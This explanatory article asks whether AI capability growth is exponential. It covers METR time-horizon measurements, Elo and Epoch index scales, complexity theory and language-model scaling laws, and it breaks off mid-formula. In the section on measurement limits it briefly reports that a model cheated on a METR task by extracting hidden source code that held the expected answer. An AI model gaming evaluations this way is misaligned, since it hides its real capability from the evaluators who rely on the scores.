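# Whether AI progress can stay exponential: growth models, scaling laws and computational complexity

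## What does it mean to say that AI progress is exponential?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. It can be fast or slow: a bacterial colony that doubles every half hour grows exponentially, and so does a deposit that earns 3% a year. Researchers have reported exponential growth in several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software task that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many tasks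 that take a person a month.

The dispute is mainly about the shape of AI improvement, what produces it and how long it can continue, rather than whether models have improved. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) call the recent gains undeniable but argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Others, working from much the same data, expect the curve to steepen as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research.

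### Five growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Under a power law, y = a·t^b, multiplying the elapsed time t by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. If b = 2, for example, doubling t quadruples y. In exponential growth, y = a·e^(kt), y grows at a rate proportional to its current size and doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time.

A logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, has a ceiling. Its growth rate depends on its current size and on the fraction of the ceiling remaining. It therefore starts nearly exponential, grows fastest at an inflection point halfway to the ceiling, and then levels off. Hyperbolic growth, y = c/(T − t), has a rate proportional to the square of the current size. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before the date T. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation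 must stop applying before T.

The table follows one example of each curve. All five start from the value 2 at t = 1.

| Curve | Formula | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 8 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2t | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Power law | 2t² | 2 | 8 | 32 | 72 | 128 | 200 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 100/(1 + 98·2^(−t)) | 2 | 3.9 | 14 | 40 | 72 | 91 |
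| Hyperbolic, T = 10 | 18/(10 − t) | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | infinite |

From t = 2 onwards the columns are equally spaced, so the exponential quadruples from each column to the next. The power law quadruples only when t doubles, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. It is still ahead of the exponential at t = 6, but it is behind by t = 8 and never catches up, because its percentage growth per period keeps shrinking. The hyperbolic curve still has the lowest value in the table at t = 8, then exceeds every finite number within two more units of time.

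On ordinary axes, the linear case is a straight line, the logistic is a stretched S, and the hyperbola rises without limit as it approaches T. The power law and the exponential both bend upwards and are hard to tell apart by eye.

A semi-logarithmic chart has an evenly spaced time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much height as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor each period, so it appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The linear and power-law curves flatten over time, the logistic starts straight and then bends towards the horizontal, and the hyperbola bends upwards. METR's well-known chart uses these axes, so a straight line on it indicates exponential progress, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

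On a log-log chart, equal distances along either axis represent equal factors. The power law is a straight line with slope b, and the linear example is one with slope 1. The exponential bends upwards, the logistic bends upwards and then levels off, and the hyperbola stays almost flat until shortly before T.

Whether a curve is called linear or exponential also depends on the quantity being plotted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A "linear" fit therefore means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and an "exponential" fit means that it grows double-exponentially, which is far faster.

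### How METR estimates a time horizon

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. METR instead rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, a scale with no upper limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

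Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, a person takes about three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, but had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each AI agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it use tools, then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every run as a success or a failure.

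For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.86, with natural logarithms. This β reproduces the roughly fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons. The formula then gives an 80% chance of success on 24-minute tasks and a 20% chance on ten-hour tasks.

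The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's results vary widely. METR's example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which then had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The second step is a straight line. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date d:

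log h = β₀ + β₁ · d

If log h grows linearly with time, h grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/β₁. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The researchers trust this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon. If it raises them all by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope doesn't change.

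### Current readings

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a revised suite of 228 tasks, and compared the trends under the old and new versions (METR, 2026). METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first figure in the right-hand column combines old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

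| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time is thus close to seven months, and the later fits give about four months or three. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had mentioned a possible shift in 2024 to four-month doubling. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

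Comparing two models gives a rough check on the middle figure. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the new suite, and GPT-5, released 877 days later, has a horizon of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or just under six doublings of about 148 days each.

The 89-day figure deserves the most caution because it rests on the shortest run of models and METR published no interval for it. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. Moving to the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the models did not change. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The January figures also predate METR's correction of a statistical error in its estimates in March 2026.

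### Where the measurements give out

The logistic fit can place an upper bound on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. The TH1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the width of that interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* to the model having nearly saturated the test suite. If the horizon doubles every four months, an interval that wide covers more than a year of progress.

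In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current task suite. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

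So the TH1.1 suite can no longer measure the strongest models reliably, and a straight line through its latest points is weak evidence about progress in the most recent months. METR has since updated its tests. The November update has far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still follow an exponential path on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by the update's contributors Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, nonetheless describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

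### Exponential cost and hard problems

Computer scientists also use "exponential" in complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. For a delivery route, n might be the number of cities. An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes, usually on the hardest input of a given size (the worst case). The running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Doubling n quadruples a running time of n², whereas adding just 1 to n doubles an exponential running time of 2^n.

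A complexity class is a set of problems that algorithms can solve within a stated limit on time or memory. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as whether a road network has a route between two towns shorter than a given length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to verify, given the right evidence. One example is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance. Adding up the length of a suitable tour confirms that the answer is yes, but finding the tour may be much harder.

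Every problem in P is also in NP. Computer scientists have tried since the early 1970s to prove whether the two classes are the same, and most expect that they differ. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not determine how hard a typical case is, or how hard it is to find a good answer that may not be the best one.

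### What the trend leaves open

Several processes could produce the straight line on METR's chart. One is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI. Another is exponential growth in the inputs. Ge and colleagues propose a succession of technologies whose effects multiply. Each follows its own S-curve, and a new one takes off as the last one levels out. These explanations can all fit the past data but imply different ends to the trend. Growth that comes from inputs slows when money or chips run short, whereas growth that comes from successive technologies slows when the inventions stop.

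Hard problems might also limit progress. If the computation needed to solve a problem doubles with each unit of size, then doubling the available computing power every year increases the size of problem that can be solved by only one unit a year. Exponential growth in resources then produces only linear growth in results. Whether this limits AI depends on which problems an AI system has to solve and whether it needs exact answers to the worst cases.

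Exponential and logistic curves are hard to tell apart early on. At t = 2 in the first table, the exponential and the logistic with a ceiling of 100 differ by 2%. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same starting value, the two curves still differ by less than 2% at t = 4. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, because when only the early part of the curve is available, small changes in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasting when growth will slow therefore requires evidence about what drives it, as well as the curve itself.

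## Does the answer depend on how progress is measured?

"Exponential" describes how a number grows, so we have to specify which number is growing before we can look for what drives the growth. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, which means its logarithm has grown linearly. Unlike length and mass, AI capability has no unit of its own, so people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether progress has been linear or exponential, as they already have about computer chess.

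### Thirty years of computer chess

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to argue that self-improving AI need not lead to an explosion of intelligence. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power grew exponentially, by Felten's figure of about 60% a year, and chess algorithms also improved exponentially. Felten reasoned that if designing better machines is like playing better chess, a self-improving machine's intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

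Felten's ratings were Elo ratings, which chess officials use to rank players. The system predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, and E is A's expected score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Rearranging the formula gives the odds:

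E / (1 − E) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. If we define each player's strength as S = 10^(R/400), A's odds against B are S_A/S_B. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and an Elo rating is the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, apart from some constants.

Some of Felten's readers objected that linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in quality. The arithmetic supports this objection, since gaining 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds of beating any fixed opponent by 1.33 each year. At that rate, the odds double about every 2.4 years and rise more than 5,000-fold over 30 years.

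Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He accepted that the exponentiated rating, which he named ExpElo, makes exactly the same predictions as Elo, and that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one or the reverse. He argued that the useful question is which measure is more natural. He chose Elo for chess because officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

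That is a weak reason for preferring Elo, because the same classes are just as regular on the other scale, where each class is about 3.2 times as strong as the one below. Sami Liedes, commenting on the post, objected that the only real data are a ranking of players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess.

Part of his original argument still holds after the change of scale. Computing power doubled every 18 months and the odds doubled about every 29 months, so output still grew more slowly than hardware alone. But exponential growth that is slower than hardware's is a much milder case of diminishing returns than linear growth.

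Felten also expected growth to stop on both scales, because no player can do better than perfect play. Suppose a program errs on 1% of its moves and makes 50 moves a game. It errs about once every two games, so it plays roughly half its games perfectly and should score 50% in those against a perfect opponent. Even if it loses all the others, it scores 25% overall, which puts it within about 200 points of perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600. The best program on his chart, Stockfish, was then at about 3400, and he thought DeepMind's AlphaZero might be at 3500. One reader, an International Master in correspondence chess, doubted that programs were so close to perfect. He proposed testing them on positions with seven pieces or fewer, for which complete tables of perfect play exist.

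Draws have since made the strongest programs harder to rate. According to *General capability*, Lewis's (2026) essay on measuring AI, the weaker of two top programs would draw endlessly against the stronger one from the normal starting position. Tournaments therefore start from unbalanced positions. This separates the programs again, but it's debatable whether the resulting ratings still measure skill at ordinary chess.

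### No agreed scale for intelligence

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential, and that overall measures of AI are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some equate it with a range of capabilities, while François Chollet, whom Ord cites, equates it with how efficiently a system acquires new ones. Even if researchers agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them on a scale.

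Lewis explains the difference with temperature. Each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Kelvin has a true zero, so 2 K is twice as hot as 1 K. A claim of steady gains requires a scale with equal steps, like Celsius, and a claim of growth by a constant factor also requires a true zero, as in Kelvin. A ranking isn't enough for either claim. Ord notes that AI progress could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

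A finite improvement can look infinite on some scales. Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite if a system stops making mistakes, even though its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, at any length, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

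### One set of models, two growth curves

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure that gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to follow progress for longer than any one benchmark allows. On a test hard enough to separate this year's models, older models score close to zero, and within a year or two new models may get nearly everything right.

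The researchers assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The odds of success are e^(α(C − D)), so capability appears in the exponent, as a rating does in the Elo formula.

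Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The fit used neither release dates nor computing power, so it does not assume a trend over time. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the researchers set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The capability of leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

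They then compared these scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

h = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

With h in minutes, the formula gives just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. Its R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction, compared with 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a single benchmark of difficult science questions.

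Linear growth in capability scores corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the score C rises by 0.55 in a year, the time horizon h is multiplied by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. Ho and colleagues describe this as a doubling time of around five months, but in a footnote they calculate about four, which is consistent with a factor of 7.6 a year. A doubling time of five months corresponds to growth of 0.45 units a year, the lower end of their interval.

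The current ECI gives much the same rate. Epoch AI reports that the index combines 41 benchmarks on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend data. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. Lewis calls the straight ECI chart and the steep time-horizon chart "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

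The relationship between computing power and progress also depends on the scale used. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.4 capability units on average. Their formula converts that into a roughly fourfold increase in time horizon, though the slopes for the individual families imply anything from a threefold to a more than fivefold increase. As in chess, multiplying the input adds a fixed amount on one scale and multiplies the result by a smaller factor on the other.

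### Why percentage scores flatten near 100%

The logistic formula also shows what steady progress looks like on an ordinary benchmark. In this example, the test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and a model's ECI rises ten points at a time. The last column uses the rule of five ECI points per doubling.

| ECI | Expected score | Gain in percentage points | Odds of success | Time horizon (first row = 1) |
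|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1.8% | – | 0.02 | 1 |
| 140 | 11.9% | 10.1 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 150 | 50.0% | 38.1 | 1 | 16 |
| 160 | 88.1% | 38.1 | 7.4 | 64 |
| 170 | 98.2% | 10.1 | 55 | 256 |
| 180 | 99.8% | 1.6 | 403 | 1,024 |

Someone who saw only the percentages would report a breakthrough followed by a plateau, even though the underlying improvement was steady. The score flattens near 100% because few questions are left to get right, so the flattening is not evidence for or against a slowdown.

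Progress also looks faster on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are equally difficult, but that scores rise much faster with capability on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is less than a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

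Converting percentages to odds straightens the curve in theory, but the conversion is unreliable for scores near 100%. On a test of 300 questions, the difference between 98.2% and 99.8% is about five answers, and a few errors in the answer key could hide it. Epoch therefore includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences in how benchmarks are scored.

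### Do these scales measure capability?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not change linearly with it. Lewis disputes that the steps are equal, because their size depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, only shifted or stretched. Other S-shaped curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. He thinks this has little effect on the broad trend. He is more concerned that benchmark designers choose tests that separate the current leading models, so the scale changes as the models do.

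A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with more coding tests would rank those models higher.

Time horizons are measured in hours, a real unit with a true zero, but Lewis objects that taking hours literally as units of capability has odd consequences. The estimated horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any exponential trend eventually produces comparisons like this.

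He thinks the exponential may come from how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need may rise exponentially, so steady gains in skill would produce exponential gains in task length. Psychologists find that people's task completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On some tasks taken from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to provide the human baseline times. Lewis calculates that each doubling of the horizon on METR's suite corresponds to completing about 6% more of the tasks, so the raw score rises in a nearly straight line.

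This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as an amount of intelligence, but it doesn't refute METR's narrower finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling. A company deciding whether to give AI a week-long project wants to know whether it can complete work of that length, whatever the right scale for intelligence is.

### Choosing a scale for forecasting

Changing the scale does not by itself change a forecast. Suppose we want to predict when the leading time horizon will rise from 16 hours to 160, about a month of work. That increase is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 ECI points by Epoch's rule. It would take about 14 months whether we assume one doubling every 4.3 months or a gain of 14 points a year.

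The forecast depends on which quantity is assumed to rise steadily. If the horizon instead kept adding as many hours each year as it did in the year before it reached 16 hours, the same rise would take more than ten years. Past horizons fit that assumption badly, because the yearly additions have been growing.

Most benchmarks offer little help with this choice. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob describes them as grab-bags of tasks whose scores have no natural unit. If a model's score on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems in the version Vaintrob discusses, rises by 20 percentage points, the model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob thinks such scores can be used to rank models roughly and mark milestones, but that extending their trend lines is a mistake. Combining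 many benchmarks may not fix this, because 20 tests built in similar ways could provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Vaintrob is more comfortable with quantities that matter outside the test, such as time horizons, how much faster people work with AI help, and how much profit an AI agent makes. Data on usage and economic effects are usually even more meaningful, but they arrive later and are harder to collect. Similarly, a forecast of AI's running costs should track prices, and a forecast of its effect on science should track research results.

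Those outcomes need not grow at the same rate as the capabilities behind them. Felten made this point about computing, which he estimated had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades. Each doubling of computing power helped researchers find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health improved at a pace he compared to a savings account paying 1% interest.

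## Do capability gains follow a stable scaling law?

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index both track capability over time, whereas a scaling law relates a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computing power (compute) used to train it. Developers choose these in advance, so a stable law would let them predict what a larger model could do before paying to train it. The laws for the first stage of training describe prediction error well over an enormous range of compute, but they predict much less reliably which tasks a model can do. Researchers have so far tested the newer laws for reinforcement learning only over short ranges.

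### The pretraining laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in each resource as long as the others are not in short supply:

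L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is the compute, split optimally between model size and training length. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The compute law held across eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth changed 40-fold. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, but noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

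Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor in their formula. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

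For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Developers lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

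To test their version, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to Gopher's 300 billion, and did better on a wide range of tasks. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, of which 0.05 comes from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited data, so Gopher had far more to gain from extra text than from extra parameters. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, with 0.08 from size and 0.16 from data.

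### How much compute halves the loss?

No amount of compute can remove E, so what matters is how fast the rest of the loss falls. This is the reducible loss, L − E. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, which means that a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best choice, N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). Putting this into the formula gives:

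L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, the exponent is about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)). Halving it again takes another factor of 90, for a total of more than 8,000 times the original compute.

The result depends on the data and the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results for C4, a collection of web text, assuming that α and β are equal. This gave 0.353 for both, which lowers the compute factor from 90 to about 50. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their exponents with classical theory, which suggests values around 1/2 for simple two-layer networks and for standard training methods. If both exponents were 1/2, the compute factor would be 16.

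| Source of the exponents | Quantity halved | Exponent for compute | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.154 | about 90 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | Reducible loss | 0.176 | about 50 |
| Classical theory, both exponents 1/2 | Reducible loss | 0.25 | 16 |

The top row isn't comparable with the others, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor on loss. Toby Ord uses that formula in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) to argue that compute has extremely poor returns. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss and calculates that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. The reciprocal of loss is one of many possible scales, and Ord accepts that the practical value of AI may rise much faster than technical measures like this one.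 He concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

### Does the exponent stay the same?

A forecast based on these laws is sound only if the exponent holds over the whole forecast range and loss reliably predicts performance on useful tasks.

Small differences in a scaling law's estimated exponent produce large differences in its long-range predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues used several methods to estimate the best amount of training data for a model of a given size. For a model with 400 million parameters, two of their methods gave 7.7 billion and 9.2 billion tokens, a difference of about 20%. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, far larger than any they trained, the same methods gave 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion tokens, an almost fivefold difference.

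They also found that the lowest loss at each level of compute does not fall on a perfectly straight line on a log-log chart, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest. Ord takes the bend as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law. But a floor E on the loss would produce a bend by itself, because the total loss flattens as it nears E even if the reducible loss follows an exact power law.

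*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as a forecasting tool. The formula describes the results well when fitted to their whole dataset, but when fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicts those that used more less accurately. The errors grow as the gap in compute widens. A formula can therefore fit results well over many orders of magnitude and still forecast poorly beyond that range.

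### Why would loss follow a power law?

Theorists have two main explanations, which imply different breaking points.

One explanation for the power law depends on the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Suppose a network with N parameters divides the space of possible inputs into about N regions and fits a flat surface in each. In d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). Halving the width takes twice as many regions if the data lie along a line, but 1,024 times as many if they fill ten dimensions. The network's error is proportional to the square of the region's width, and the extra loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error, so the extra loss falls as N^(−4/d). On these assumptions, Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 corresponds to data with about 12 dimensions.

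If this explanation is right, the scaling law holds only as long as the patterns in the data stay smooth at finer and finer scales. Its exponent would change if developers switched to data with more or fewer dimensions.

The other explanation treats a model's knowledge as many separate skills, a few common and most rare. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to 1/n^a. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, α equals a. If each skill takes the same number of examples to learn, a model trained on D tokens learns a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), so β equals a/(1+a).

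The published exponents allow a rough check of the theory. If the exponent for parameters, α, is 0.34, the theory implies that the exponent for data, β, is 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28. However, the theory requires β to be smaller than α, and Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data than for parameters.

If a model learns in this way, it may acquire each skill suddenly, and the loss falls smoothly only because there are so many skills. The law would break if the model ran out of skills to learn, and the loss would then drop to its floor faster than a power law. It would also break if the remaining skills were so rare that the available text contained too few examples of them, though developers could then produce examples of the skills they wanted.

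### From loss to useful tasks

A skill can matter a lot to users but appear so rarely in ordinary text that learning it hardly changes the loss. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

Average loss also hides differences between kinds of text. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the loss per byte fell by 11% on GitHub code but by less than 3% on mathematics problems. An earlier model, Jurassic-1, did better than Chinchilla on those problems. Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model's loss falls on one kind of text, its loss on other kinds falls roughly in step, but this finding doesn't relate loss to capability.

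A more direct test compares pretraining compute with benchmark scores rather than with loss. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a trend to eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other, so training methods had probably changed little. The post then used the trend to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given about ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the prediction.

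This evidence comes from one model and a handful of benchmarks, but it is evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped working. Ord says the scaling of pretraining had stalled by late 2024. According to tmychow, developers kept most frontier models smaller than GPT-4 because they had found much cheaper ways to improve performance.

Many developers also train smaller models on far more data than is optimal under the scaling law, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The law's optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards.

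### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Since late 2024, developers have greatly increased the compute they spend on reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage of training, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-curve to the results:

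R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

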